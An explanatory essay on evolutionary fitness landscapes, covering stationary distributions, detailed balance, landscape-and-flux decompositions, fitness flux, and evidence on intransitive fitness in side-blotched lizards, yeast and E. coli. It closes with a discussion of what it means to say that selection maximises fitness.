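With $N=1{,}000$ copies of the gene and a fitness advantage of $s=0.001$, a fitter mutant takes over a less fit population with probability 0.0023. A less fit mutant takes over a fitter population with probability 0.0003, compared with 0.001 for a mutation that has no effect on fitness. The ratio of the first two probabilities is $e^{2(N-1)s}$, or about 7.4. If mutation is equally common in both directions, the population therefore spends 7.4 times as long in the fitter type as in the less fit one, which is 88% of the time. With 100 copies of the gene, it spends 55% of the time in the fitter type. With 10,000, the fitter type is favoured by about 480 million to one.

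For any number of types with fixed fitnesses $f_i$ and symmetric mutation rates, the long-run probability of type $i$ is proportional to $e^{2(N-1)f_i}$. The logarithm of this probability gives each type a height proportional to its fitness. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* draws an analogy with physics in which the logarithm of fitness (here the growth rate) corresponds to minus the energy, and population size to the inverse of temperature. A small population spends more time among less fit types than a large one does, just as a hot object spends more time in high-energy states than a cold one does.

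These populations satisfy detailed balance, meaning that in the long run they switch from type $i$ to type $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. According to *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics*, this holds for any assignment of fixed fitnesses to genotypes, provided that it would hold without selection. For any closed chain of types, the switching rates can be multiplied in one direction and the result divided by the product of the rates in the opposite direction. With symmetric mutation, the logarithm of this ratio is $2(N-1)$ times the chain's loop sum, so detailed balance holds exactly when all the loop sums are zero.

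The most likely outcome need not be the fittest, because more genotypes may produce a less fit one. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* uses a formula in which the long-run probability of an outcome is proportional to its probability without selection multiplied by $e^{2NF}$, where $F$ is its fitness and $N$ is the number of copies of the gene in the population. If one genotype has an advantage of 0.001 over a thousand others that are all alike, a population with 1,000 copies of the gene has the fittest genotype only 0.7% of the time, although that genotype is 7.4 times as likely as any other. With 10,000 copies, the population almost always has the fittest genotype.

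Something also rises steadily if we look at many populations at once. Imagine a large number of separate populations under the same conditions, and let $P_i$ be the fraction of them that consist of type $i$. These fractions obey the same kind of equation as allele frequencies under mutation alone, so their relative entropy falls. Substituting the long-run probabilities shows that the following quantity rises:

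$$\sum_i P_i f_i-\frac{1}{2(N-1)}\sum_i P_i\ln P_i .$$

The sum on the left is average fitness, and the rest is larger when the populations are more varied. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* uses the name "free fitness" for the equilibrium value of such a quantity (apart from a constant factor), by analogy with free energy in physics. If all the populations start with the fitter of two types, with 1,000 copies and an advantage of 0.001, drift carries 12% of the populations to the other type. Average fitness then falls by 0.00012, but free fitness rises by 0.00006. Because detailed balance holds, the fractions also follow the gradient of free fitness under some metric. Free fitness is therefore a potential, but it ranks collections of populations, so the fitness of a single population can still fall. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, place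 the analogy in a more general framework and use it to justify an approximation for traits such as body size.

When several types are present at once, the state is again a list of frequencies. Yuzbashyan and colleagues show that if selection, mutation and drift each have a potential, long-run probabilities again satisfy detailed balance. For two alleles that mutate into each other at the rate $\mu$, the probability density of frequency $x$ is proportional to

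$$[x(1-x)]^{2N\mu-1}\,e^{2Nsx}.$$

Without selection, mutation alone would take the population to a frequency of one half. But at a rate of one mutation per million copies, a population with 10,000 copies is about 24 times less likely to be near one half than near 1%. With 10 million copies, one half becomes the most likely frequency. So, depending on population size, a landscape made from long-run probabilities can have a valley at the frequency where the population would settle without drift.

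### Splitting motion into a landscape and a flux

If detailed balance fails, long-run probabilities can still exist, but they no longer account for all the motion. One example is rock-paper-scissors with rare mutations, in a population that again has 1,000 copies and where each type has an advantage of 0.001 over the one it beats. By symmetry, the population spends a third of its time as each type, so a landscape built from these probabilities is flat. But the population switches to the type that beats its current one 7.4 times as often as to the type that its current one beats. If each copy mutates to each of the other types at a rate of one in a million per generation, the population completes a cycle through the three types every 1.5 million generations on average.

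The physicist Jin Wang's landscape-and-flux theory describes both parts. Cai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Physical Mechanisms Underlying the Emergence of Collective Order*, a paper of which Wang is a co-author, apply it to simulated flocks. The landscape is the logarithm of the long-run probability (with a minus sign in their version, so that likely states are basins). The flux is the net flow of probability that remains once the probabilities have stopped changing. If random kicks have the same strength $\kappa$ in all directions, the flux is

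$$J=FP-\kappa\nabla P,$$

where $F$ is the velocity without noise and $P$ the long-run probability density.

For the spiral, $P$ is proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\kappa}$, a round hill centred on the origin. Subtracting $\kappa\nabla P$ leaves $J=(-y,x)P$. The velocity therefore splits into $(-x,-y)$, which goes straight up the hill, and $(-y,x)$, which goes round it at constant height. The flux is needed to tell which way the state turns, because the landscape shows only where the state is likely to be.

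Another physicist, Ping Ao, proposed a split that can also describe a process without noise:

$$F=(S+Q)\,\nabla\varphi .$$

Here $S$ is a symmetric matrix that never turns an uphill direction into a downhill one, and $Q$ is antisymmetric, so $Q\nabla\varphi$ is perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla\varphi$. Only the $S$ term can change the height $\varphi$, and it can't lower it.

Wang, Xu and Jiao (2013), in *Landscape construction in non-gradient dynamics*, used Ao's split to argue that an adaptive landscape can exist without gradient dynamics. (The first author is Xinan Wang, not Jin Wang.) They chose a model with two loci that others had judged to have no landscape because it fails the derivative test. Its state consists of the frequency shared by two favourable alleles, $A$ and $B$, and the linkage disequilibrium between them. They built a landscape for each of these cases:

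| Case | Height they used |
|---|---|
| No recombination | Mean fitness |
| $A$ and $B$ are each useful alone | The frequency of the favourable alleles |
| $A$ and $B$ are harmful alone but useful together | Minus the length of the path still to travel |

In the case with two harmful alleles, the population can end up with both or neither, so the landscape has two peaks. Shifting one half of the landscape by a constant makes the two halves meet at the boundary.

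Wang and colleagues concluded that the derivative test is irrelevant to whether an adaptive landscape exists. That is correct if "landscape" means a Lyapunov function, but the test was for a potential in the ordinary sense, which their model still lacks. Without recombination, mean fitness was already known to be a potential in the Shahshahani metric, and in that case the model fails the ordinary test for the same reason as the example with three types. They also use "conservative" for the part of the motion that leaves height unchanged, although this part makes the process fail the test for a conservative field.

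The split is easy to obtain, because their formulas give $S$ and $Q$ for any Lyapunov function. They acknowledge that the landscape isn't unique. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* presents a similar common form, under mild technical assumptions, for processes that climb a function and processes that keep one constant. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors has such a form, with the product of the frequencies as the height and $S=0$, so the population circles a contour forever without climbing. If that counts as having an adaptive landscape, then having one doesn't imply that a population climbs.

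The flux also affects routes. Stumpf (2025), in *FlowClass.jl*, presents software that tests whether the landscape picture suits a given model, mainly for cell development. When noise drives a process with no curl between two stable states, the most likely path back retraces the path out. With curl, the two differ. The software finds substantial curl in a model of stem cells, so a cell turning into a specialised type and one being reprogrammed should take different paths. (Stumpf uses "gradient-like" for fields that are nearly free of curl, which would exclude the spiral.)

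### Fitness flux when selection changes

A landscape that changes with the environment gives no fixed ranking of states, but we can still add up the fitness gains along a path. For each small step, we multiply each type's change in frequency by its current fitness, then add the results over all types and steps. Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig named this total the fitness flux. It is the same sum used to test closed loops in the Shahshahani metric, so if fitnesses are fixed, it equals the difference in mean fitness between the ends of the path.

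Suppose type A has an advantage of 0.01 in wet years and type B has the same advantage in dry years. A long wet period raises A from 10% to 90% of the population, which adds $0.01\times0.8=0.008$ to the flux. A long dry period then takes A back to 10%. A's advantage and its change in frequency are now both negative, so this adds another 0.008. The population is back where it started, but the total flux is 0.016. If the climate had stayed wet and drift had brought A back to 10%, the total would have been zero.

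Selection alone always adds to the flux, at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Mutation and drift can subtract from it, so the total along a particular path may be negative. Mustonen and Lässig proved a limit on its average, which for a population with $N$ copies is

$$2N\langle\Phi\rangle\ \ge\ \Delta H .$$

Here $\langle\Phi\rangle$ is the average flux over all the paths the population might take. $H$ is the relative entropy between the probabilities of the population's possible states and those that mutation and drift alone would produce in the long run. The theorem requires that mutation and drift alone would satisfy detailed balance, but selection can change over time. If the probabilities are steady, $\Delta H$ is zero and the average flux can't be negative. When a population shrinks, drift becomes stronger and undoes some of the population's earlier adaptation, so the average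 flux can fall below zero. Mustonen and Lässig found these predictions consistent with experiments on bacteria and their viruses, and with genetic data from fruit flies.

Fitness flux measures how much adaptation has taken place, but it doesn't rank states, because it depends on the path. In the rock-paper-scissors population with rare mutations, every forward lap adds the loop sum of 0.003 to the flux, even though the population returns to the state it started from.

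Yuzbashyan and colleagues use related results from physics, called fluctuation theorems, to study which type takes over. Here fitnesses stay fixed, so their work sharpens predictions about drift and does not extend the theory to changing selection. With selection and drift but no mutation, the average of $e^{-2N\bar f}$ over all possible paths never changes. If $\bar f$ is the mean fitness at the start and type $i$ eventually takes over with probability $R_i$, then

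$$\sum_i R_i\,e^{-2Nf_i}=e^{-2N\bar f}.$$

With two types, this equation and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one give Kimura's formula. With more types, these two conditions don't fully determine the probabilities, and Yuzbashyan and colleagues derive the full solution separately. They also find that a common shortcut, which replaces all of a mutant's competitors with a single type of average fitness, can be substantially wrong.

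### Landscapes calculated after the fact

One objection to many of these landscapes is that we can draw them only once we know the whole process, so they summarise where a population goes without explaining why. The clearest case is the model with two harmful alleles, where Wang and colleagues had to follow each path to its end before they could give its starting point a height. The population climbs this landscape only in the sense that it has less and less distance left to travel, which is true of any process on its way to a resting place. Bárta's metric has a similar weakness because its construction uses the velocity at every state.

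A steep slope on a complete Lyapunov function need not mean strong selection, because the steepness is often a matter of choice. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove that we can choose in advance how fast such a function changes along paths, on any compact set of states outside the recurrent part.

The objection is weaker when the claim is only that a strict Lyapunov function exists. A model with cycles like Hastings's can't have such a function, so showing that a model has one rules out those cycles, however we choose the heights. Some functions also come directly from the model's ingredients. In rock-paper-scissors, we can tell from the payoffs alone whether the product of the frequencies will rise.

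The objection is weakest against Sella and Hirsh's landscape. It requires only the fitnesses, the pattern of mutation and the population size, which a biologist could in principle measure beforehand. It also gives testable predictions, such as how much more time a population should spend in its fittest type if it becomes ten times larger. But this works because fixed fitnesses already give the types consistent heights. When loop sums are not zero, we have to solve for all the long-run probabilities together, and the resulting landscape can be flat even though the population keeps cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

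## Cycles and intransitive fitness in living populations

Biologists can test whether types in living populations have consistent heights by competing them against each other or by tracking their frequencies over many generations. If the fitness differences around a loop of types don't sum to zero, no set of heights can match them exactly. Intransitive fitness, where each type in a loop beats the next, also rules out a consistent ranking. A population with intransitive fitness still may not cycle, because the type that would complete the loop may never appear.

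### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in the hills of inland California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue males hold smaller ones and guard their mates closely. According to The New York Times (2026), an orange male may guard as many as six females and a blue male only one or two. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak matings on other males' land. Orange males take females from blue ones, blue males keep yellow ones away, and yellow males slip into the large territories that orange males can't watch properly.

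Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed these lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995 and published the results in 1996. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces their paper. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The lizards mature in a year, so the full cycle took about four generations.

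Sinervo and Lively also estimated how a male's neighbours affected his access to females. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females to which a blue male had exclusive access by 0.11, on average, and increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Each yellow neighbour increased a blue male's shared access by the equivalent of 0.25 females. The effects are intransitive, since orange males gain from blue ones, blue from yellow and yellow from orange. The figures can't be summed around this loop, however, because they mix exclusive and shared access.

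A single cycle is weak evidence of a regular pattern. Sinervo and Lively counted between 62 and 127 males a year, few enough for chance to matter. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted a version of the replicator equation with separate generations to a much longer record, counts of males from 1990 to 2013. They also used counts from three other sites, which biologists had stocked in 1999 with the offspring of laboratory crosses. One site started with mostly orange alleles (52%), one with mostly yellow (56%), and one with more blue alleles than any other kind (44%). In their full model, chance affects the frequencies as if only about 34 males bred each year. A colour with a 40% share would then typically gain or lose about 8 percentage points a year at random.

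Let $a_{ij}$ be the estimated fitness of colour $i$ among males of colour $j$, with $O$, $B$ and $Y$ for the three colours. Among blue males, orange did better than yellow. Among yellow males, blue did better than orange, and among orange males, yellow did better than blue. Adding these comparisons gives

$$a_{OB}+a_{BY}+a_{YO}>a_{YB}+a_{OY}+a_{BO}.$$

A potential in the Shahshahani metric exists only if the two sides are equal. They aren't equal for these payoffs, so the payoffs have no such potential, and the loop sum for equal mixtures isn't zero.

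But each colour also did worst among males of its own colour, so either of the other two can spread when it is rare, and no colour can drive another out. If summer heat and population density stayed at their average levels, the model would spiral in to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. It would get there within eight years unless one of the colours started below 10%. This balance is evolutionarily stable, so the continuous-time version of the model has a Lyapunov function while all three colours are present. The estimated payoffs therefore produce a gradient-like process even though their loop sum is not zero.

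The real population keeps oscillating, with a period of four to five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to heat and density, which shift the balance point substantially in most years, so the population is always moving towards a new one. Shared weather would also explain why all four populations synchronised within ten generations despite their different starting points. On this account, frequency dependence sets the cycle's direction and changing conditions keep it going, so it partly resembles the trait that followed the climate.

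Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two alleles behind the lizards' three colours, whereas earlier models assumed one for each colour. The two alleles are versions of a stretch of DNA next to a gene called SPR, which affects both pigments and brain chemistry. All 44 orange males in the sample had two copies of the orange version, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue version. The team estimates that about 91% of yellow males also have at least one blue copy, and found no third version that sets yellow males apart. They propose that a male with the blue version turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory falls vacant. Fourteen years of counts also fit this explanation, because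 blue and yellow males tend to become common in the same years, when orange males are scarce.

The lizards therefore have three strategies but only two inherited types, and two types can't form an intransitive loop. In continuous time, a population with two types can't cycle. But most of these lizards live for only a year, so their generations are nearly separate, and an allele's frequency can overshoot its equilibrium. Corl and colleagues simulated separate generations and found cycles in some versions of their model. One version took six generations per cycle, close to the roughly five-year cycle seen in the field, whereas the model with three alleles took 44. The lizards show a cycle over time, but overshooting and changing conditions may cause it without any intransitive loop among inherited types.

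Similar cycles seem to be rare elsewhere. Sinervo later described the same game in a second lizard species, with orange, white and yellow males, according to UC Santa Cruz's campus news. But colour forms alone don't imply such a game. The European common wall lizard also has them, and *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports no matching differences in behaviour.

### A yeast lineage that lost to its own ancestor

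The lizard colours live side by side. In other populations, new types replace old ones, and each type might outcompete the one before it while the latest is still less fit than a distant ancestor. Testing this requires competing living organisms against extinct ones, which microbiologists can do in the laboratory by freezing samples and reviving them later.

Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, worked with about 600 yeast populations that had reproduced asexually for 1,000 generations. In one of them, a strain from the end of the experiment unexpectedly lost to the ancestor. They then competed strains from generations 0 (Early), 335 (Intermediate) and 1,000 (Late) of this population in pairs, each at several starting frequencies.

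Intermediate was 3.8% fitter than Early, and Late was 1.2% fitter than Intermediate. With exact heights, Late would have been 5.0% fitter than Early, but it often lost. The loop sum is

$$d_{LI}+d_{IE}+d_{EL}=1.2\%+3.8\%+d_{EL},$$

where $d_{EL}$ is Early's advantage over Late. Whenever Early won, this sum was above 5.0%, and all three terms were positive, so fitness was intransitive.

The cause was a virus that lives in yeast cells and passes only from parent to offspring. It produces a toxin that kills other yeast and makes its host immune to that toxin. Early cells had both the toxin and the immunity, Intermediate cells had lost the toxin, and Late cells had lost both, so the toxin killed Late cells when they competed with Early cells. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from Early, Late became 4.3% fitter than Early at every frequency. They also found that the virus has no measurable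 effect on its host's fitness unless one competitor makes the toxin and the other lacks immunity. Without the virus, Intermediate should therefore be about 3.8% fitter than Early, which gives a loop sum of only 1.2% + 3.8% − 4.3% = 0.7%.

The virus lost its toxin because the hundred or so virus particles in each cell also compete with one another. Buskirk and colleagues created cells that contained both the original virus and a mutant that made no toxin, then regrew each line from a single cell seven times to limit competition between cells. Every line lost its ability to kill. The mutant virus spread within cells without making them any fitter, while mutations in the yeast's own genes did raise their fitness. Once no cell in the population made toxin, immunity to it was useless, and the population lost that too.

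Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, call this an example of evolution going round in circles. The comparisons between strains form a circle, but the population never completed it. Among 142 populations descended from the same ancestor, Buskirk and colleagues saw none regain killing ability or immunity after losing it. Even if a mutant in the Late population recovered the original virus, it would probably die out, because a few killer cells make little toxin and Late wins when it starts out common enough. Early beats Late only when an experimenter adds many ancestral cells at once, so Early, Intermediate and Late still have a consistent ranking if we count only takeovers that begin with a rare mutant.

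About half of the 142 populations lost some or all of their killing ability, and about 10% ended up with neither killing ability nor immunity. The populations with neither might also lose to their ancestor, but Buskirk and colleagues traced the full loop in only one population.

Paquin and Adams reported intransitive fitness in yeast in 1983. They grew the yeast in chemostats, vessels with a steady supply of fresh medium, and kept glucose scarce. According to the summary by Wenger, Piotrowski and colleagues (2011) in *Hunger Artists*, each successive strain in some populations was fitter than the one before, but not always fitter than the ancestor. Buskirk and colleagues doubt that these strains formed a single line of descent. Paquin and Adams inferred six takeovers in 305 generations, but the most beneficial mutations known in these conditions give an advantage of about 30%, and even they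 would each need at least 150 generations to take over a population that large. The strains were more likely contemporaries competing with each other.

Wenger and colleagues retested five strains from this and a similar experiment, and all five were fitter than their ancestor in the original conditions. This result doesn't rule out intransitive fitness, because the evolved strains and the ancestor competed against a common reference strain instead of against each other. This method gives each strain a single fitness value, so it always produces a consistent ranking. If Buskirk and colleagues had used only Intermediate as a reference, Late would have looked 5.0% fitter than Early.

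### Frequent but modest departures in *E. coli*

Much of what biologists know about long-term evolution in the laboratory comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes, the populations live in flasks of glucose medium. Every day, 1% of each population goes into a fresh flask and grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations. The bacteria don't exchange genes, and the conditions stay the same, so you might expect fitnesses to be fixed.

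In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested this with five beneficial mutations that were common early in the experiment. They used the ancestor, the five single mutants and all ten double mutants, and started each contest with the focal strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99%. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on its frequency, and it usually shrank as the strain became more common. In at least two pairs it changed sign, so that each strain could spread when rare and the two might coexist. In simulations, these effects typically added hundreds of generations to the time a mutant needs to take over.

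The study also tested for exact heights. Let $s_{ij}$ be the fitness of strain $i$ minus that of strain $j$, measured as the change in the logarithm of their ratio over one daily cycle. With exact heights, $s_{ij}=s_{ik}-s_{jk}$ for any third strain $k$, so the quantity

$$v=s_{ij}-s_{ik}+s_{jk}$$

should be zero. Since $s_{ki}=-s_{ik}$, this is the loop sum for the three strains. Several combinations clearly departed from zero, typically by around 20% per cycle in either direction. Dividing by 6.7 generations gives roughly 3% per generation, somewhat less than in the yeast lineage.

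Ascensao and colleagues call every such departure "non-transitivity", but in the terms used here it makes fitness non-additive, not necessarily intransitive. Part of the frequency dependence has a cause that can't produce a cycle. When a fast-growing strain is common, the glucose runs out sooner, so differences in growth have less time to add up.

For example, suppose strains A, B and C grow at rates of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 per hour, and the glucose lasts until the commoner strain has grown a hundredfold. If the common strain grows at rate $r$, this takes $\ln 100/r$ hours. A rare strain's advantage is that time multiplied by the difference in growth rates, which gives these results:

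| Rare strain | Common strain | Hours of growth | Advantage per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4.19 | 0.42 |
| B | C | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| A | C | 4.61 | 0.92 |

The loop sum is about −0.04, or 4% per cycle, but the faster strain wins every contest and the ranking never changes. As Ascensao and colleagues point out, competition for glucose can't change which strain wins, so the pairs in which the advantage changed sign must interact in some other way.

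Their loop sums also come from mixtures in which one strain was rare. As with the payoff tables earlier, a loop sum measured this way can differ from zero even when selection has a potential. The departures rule out any fixed list of fitnesses for these strains, but they don't show that the strains could cycle.

### Lineages and strains that keep their rank

Lenski's experiment also provides the best evidence for consistent ranking. Over the first 20,000 generations, the bacteria kept improving relative to their ancestor, but more and more slowly. Average fitness across the twelve populations, relative to 1 for the ancestor, was 1.48 after 5,000 generations, 1.62 after 10,000, 1.69 after 15,000 and 1.72 after 20,000. De Visser and Lenski (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli*, compared two explanations for the slowdown. Either the bacteria were approaching a plateau,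 or they were still improving as fast as ever against their recent predecessors but intransitive interactions hid this in contests with the ancestor.

The explanations predict very different fitnesses for bacteria from generation 20,000 relative to those from generation 15,000. If fitnesses are consistent, the figure should be 1.72/1.69, or about 1.02. In de Visser and Lenski's intransitive model, every interval of 5,000 generations brings the same gain as the first, so the figure should be 1.48. Adding the logarithms of these ratios over the four intervals gives a total predicted gain of $\ln 1.72\approx0.54$ in the consistent model and $4\ln1.48\approx1.57$ in the intransitive one. The difference of 1.03 is the loop sum that the intransitive model predicts for a chain from the ancestor through the four later stages and back.

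De Visser and Lenski tested this in one of the twelve populations. They took 21 samples, one every 1,000 generations, and competed them against five marked strains from generations 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000. The gains over the four intervals between those strains matched the consistent model, not the intransitive one. They concluded that intransitive interactions "were not a major feature of evolution in this population", and that later mutations were fewer, less useful, or both.

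This result is compatible with the later one from Ascensao and colleagues. De Visser and Lenski measured fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth during a contest. The bacteria grow a hundredfold each day, so their numbers rise by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ on a logarithmic scale, and a departure of 0.2 per day is about 0.04 on their ratio scale. The intransitive model predicted a loop sum about 25 times larger, so De Visser and Lenski could reject it even if many small departures existed.

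Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, mixed about 300 wild yeast strains, each with its own DNA barcode, and let them compete in six media, with 20 replicates of each. The longest runs lasted about 720 generations. In two of the media, one strain took over all 20 replicates so quickly that the team stopped those runs early. In the other four, every strain that made up at least 1% of any final population had been among the fittest 5% at the start.

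Initial fitness didn't fully determine the outcome. In one medium, five strains did well in different replicates, and their ranks sometimes changed after 200 to 300 generations. New mutations seem to have caused some of these changes. In one replicate, a strain that made up less than a thousandth of the population apparently picked up a very beneficial mutation and then spread rapidly. Khristich and colleagues couldn't rule out frequency dependence among the leading strains, and in another medium three strains may have coexisted.

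The experiment is good evidence that a strain far down the ranking rarely wins, but it is a weak test for cycles. The top 5% contains about 15 strains, and three of them could beat each other in a cycle while all three outcompeted the rest. Khristich and colleagues would not have detected such a cycle, because they measured initial fitness in the whole mixture rather than in pairs. They also left out strains that make killer toxin, the one known cause of intransitive fitness in a yeast lineage.

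### How common are strong departures?

Small departures from exact heights are probably common, since they turned up among strains only one or two mutations apart, in an environment Lenski designed to be simple. Departures large enough to reverse a ranking seem much rarer along a line of descent. In 2020, Buskirk and colleagues knew of no convincing case besides their own. Greig and Ono call circular interactions common in nature, but they mean interactions between types or species living at the same time. Even among these interactions, Corl and colleagues describe examples of rock-paper-scissors dynamics like the lizards' as rare.

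These cases cannot provide a reliable estimate of how often fitness is intransitive. Buskirk and colleagues investigated their population because one of its strains had done surprisingly badly, and Ascensao and colleagues chose mutations already known to be useful. De Visser and Lenski made the most systematic test, but in a single population. Many other experiments measure fitness against only one reference strain, so they would miss an intransitive loop.

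It is even harder to judge how common intransitive fitness is over long periods. De Visser and Lenski studied 20,000 generations in unchanging flasks, without the parasites, predators and rival species that wild populations face. The yeast result suggests that such enemies are a likely source of intransitive fitness, so it may be more common in the wild than in the laboratory. But the yeast loop appeared only when researchers brought together strains that would never otherwise have met, and most wild lineages never meet their distant ancestors again.

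We also can't infer a potential from the fact that lineages rarely return to an earlier genome. With thousands of genes, a population could wander for a very long time without repeating itself, whether or not it was climbing a potential. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described a lack of clear progress over geological time, despite good evidence of selection over short intervals, and called this "the paradox of the first tier". Intransitive fitness could produce this pattern, but so could a changing environment, and we can't test which by making extinct organisms compete.

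## What biologists mean by saying that selection maximises fitness

Ecologists who study animal behaviour often take it for granted that natural selection maximises fitness. Many population geneticists reject the idea, because mean fitness can fall under selection. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that the phrase covers several different claims. Some concern where evolution stops and others the direction in which it moves. Some concern the mean fitness of a population and others the fitness of individual organisms. Birch labels the four combinations as follows:

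- MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum.
- MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness.
- MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype (the set of observable traits) that maximises its own fitness, out of those that are feasible.
- MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards a point where every organism has such a phenotype.

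The claims about mean fitness can fail where those about individuals hold. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, illustrates this with the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animals that contest food in pairs. A hawk takes all the food from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight. Suppose the food adds 2 to growth rate and fighting subtracts 4 in total from the two hawks. A hawk then gets 2 from meeting a dove and −1 from meeting another hawk, while a dove gets 1 from another dove and nothing from a hawk. If hawks have frequency $p$, their fitness is $2-3p$, that of doves is $1-p$, and mean fitness is $1-2p^2$. A few hawks in a population of doves spread until they make up half of it, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.5. Each animal is then doing as well as it can given what the others do, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

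With the sickle-cell allele, by contrast, selection can raise mean fitness while making the best phenotype rarer. One copy of the allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that people with no copies, one copy and two copies have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2. If mating is random and the allele starts at a frequency of one half, selection reduces its frequency to one ninth. Mean fitness rises from 0.775 to its maximum of 0.911, but the share of people who are both resistant and healthy falls from 50% to 20%.

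| Claim | Hawks and doves | Sickle-cell allele |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium) | fails | holds |
| MAX-B (mean fitness, change) | fails | holds |
| MAX-C (individuals, equilibrium) | holds | fails |
| MAX-D (individuals, change) | holds | fails |

Claims about where a population stops evolving are also independent of claims about the direction in which selection pushes it. Selection could always push a population uphill and still leave it on a slope, as in Lande's equation when there is no heritable variation in the favoured direction.

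None of the four claims needs an exact potential function. MAX-B needs mean fitness to be a Lyapunov function, which is a weaker condition. MAX-D rules out endless cycling, but the quantity that rises need not be mean fitness. MAX-A and MAX-C concern only the stopping points, not how the population reaches them. A potential is necessary only for Wright's stronger claim that the slopes of mean fitness determine how gene frequencies change. Birch points out that this claim would not follow even if mean fitness never fell.

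### A maximum that is not mean fitness

A population can also have a potential when MAX-A and MAX-B are both false. In the 1980s the geneticist James Curtsinger described a function for one locus with two alleles that selection maximises even though it need not be mean fitness. The hawk-dove game shows how this is possible. Suppose the animals are haploid and one allele makes hawks and the other doves. The difference between the two fitnesses is $(2-3p)-(1-p)=1-2p$. Adding up this difference from a frequency of zero gives

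$$\Phi(p)=\int_0^p(1-2u)\,du=p(1-p),$$

and the replicator equation becomes $dp/dt=p(1-p)\,\Phi'(p)$. The population therefore climbs $\Phi$, which is a potential in the Shahshahani metric. As hawks spread from near zero to one half, $\Phi$ rises from near zero to its maximum of 0.25, while mean fitness halves.

$\Phi$ measures only how evenly mixed the population is, so the animals are not getting better at anything as it rises. With one locus and two alleles, a function like this exists whenever fitness depends continuously on frequency, because the state has only one dimension. So we can't conclude that selection improves the organisms just because it maximises something.

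### Hill-climbing and choice

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that hill-climbing doesn't justify describing evolution in terms of goals, partly because populations climb only under particular conditions, and partly because, even when they do, hill-climbing is a poor model of goal-directed choice.

The earlier landscape with two peaks, where selection took one population to the lower peak, shows why the second point matters. The change in frequency depends only on the fitnesses of the types now present, so selection does not compare the two peaks and pick the higher, as a person choosing between them would. Selection with fixed fitnesses at one locus also never takes a population down into a valley, whereas someone with a goal might accept a temporary loss to reach a higher peak.

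Mean fitness is a property of a population, but biologists who talk of goals usually mean those of an organism, such as a bird "trying" to raise as many chicks as possible. These goals conflict in the hawk-dove game, where mean fitness is highest when every animal is a dove, but any single animal in that population would do better as a hawk.

### Organisms as the maximisers

MAX-C and MAX-D fit this way of talking better because they compare the options open to an organism. The idea is that selection tends to produce organisms that behave as if they were maximising their fitness, whether or not they can reason.

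The sickle-cell case is an obvious problem for this idea. Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" addresses it by considering evolution over a longer period. A population, like a streetcar, may make several temporary stops that depend on its genetics before it reaches a final stop. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without causing anaemia could still spread, so the equilibrium would be only a temporary stop. Hammerstein argues that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. But a population gets there only if the right mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough, and theory alone can't establish that either condition holds.

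In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen tries to connect selection with individual optimisation without relying on mutation. He starts from the fact that living things look designed for survival and reproduction. Grafen argues that Darwin would have been wrong if selection were only weakly connected with this appearance of design.

The project links the Price equation to an optimisation programme of the kind economists use. The Price equation gives the change in the average of any inherited score as the score's covariance with relative fitness, provided that inheritance is unbiased. The score might be a particular allele's share of an individual's copies of a gene, but Grafen also allows hypothetical scores that no actual alleles produce. The optimisation programme consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, here an individual's expected fitness relative to the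 population's average.

Grafen calls it "scope for selection" if the average of some possible score is expected to change. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible phenotype, were it present. Grafen then proves four links:

1. If every individual is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all are equally suboptimal, there is potential but no scope.
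3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is optimal.

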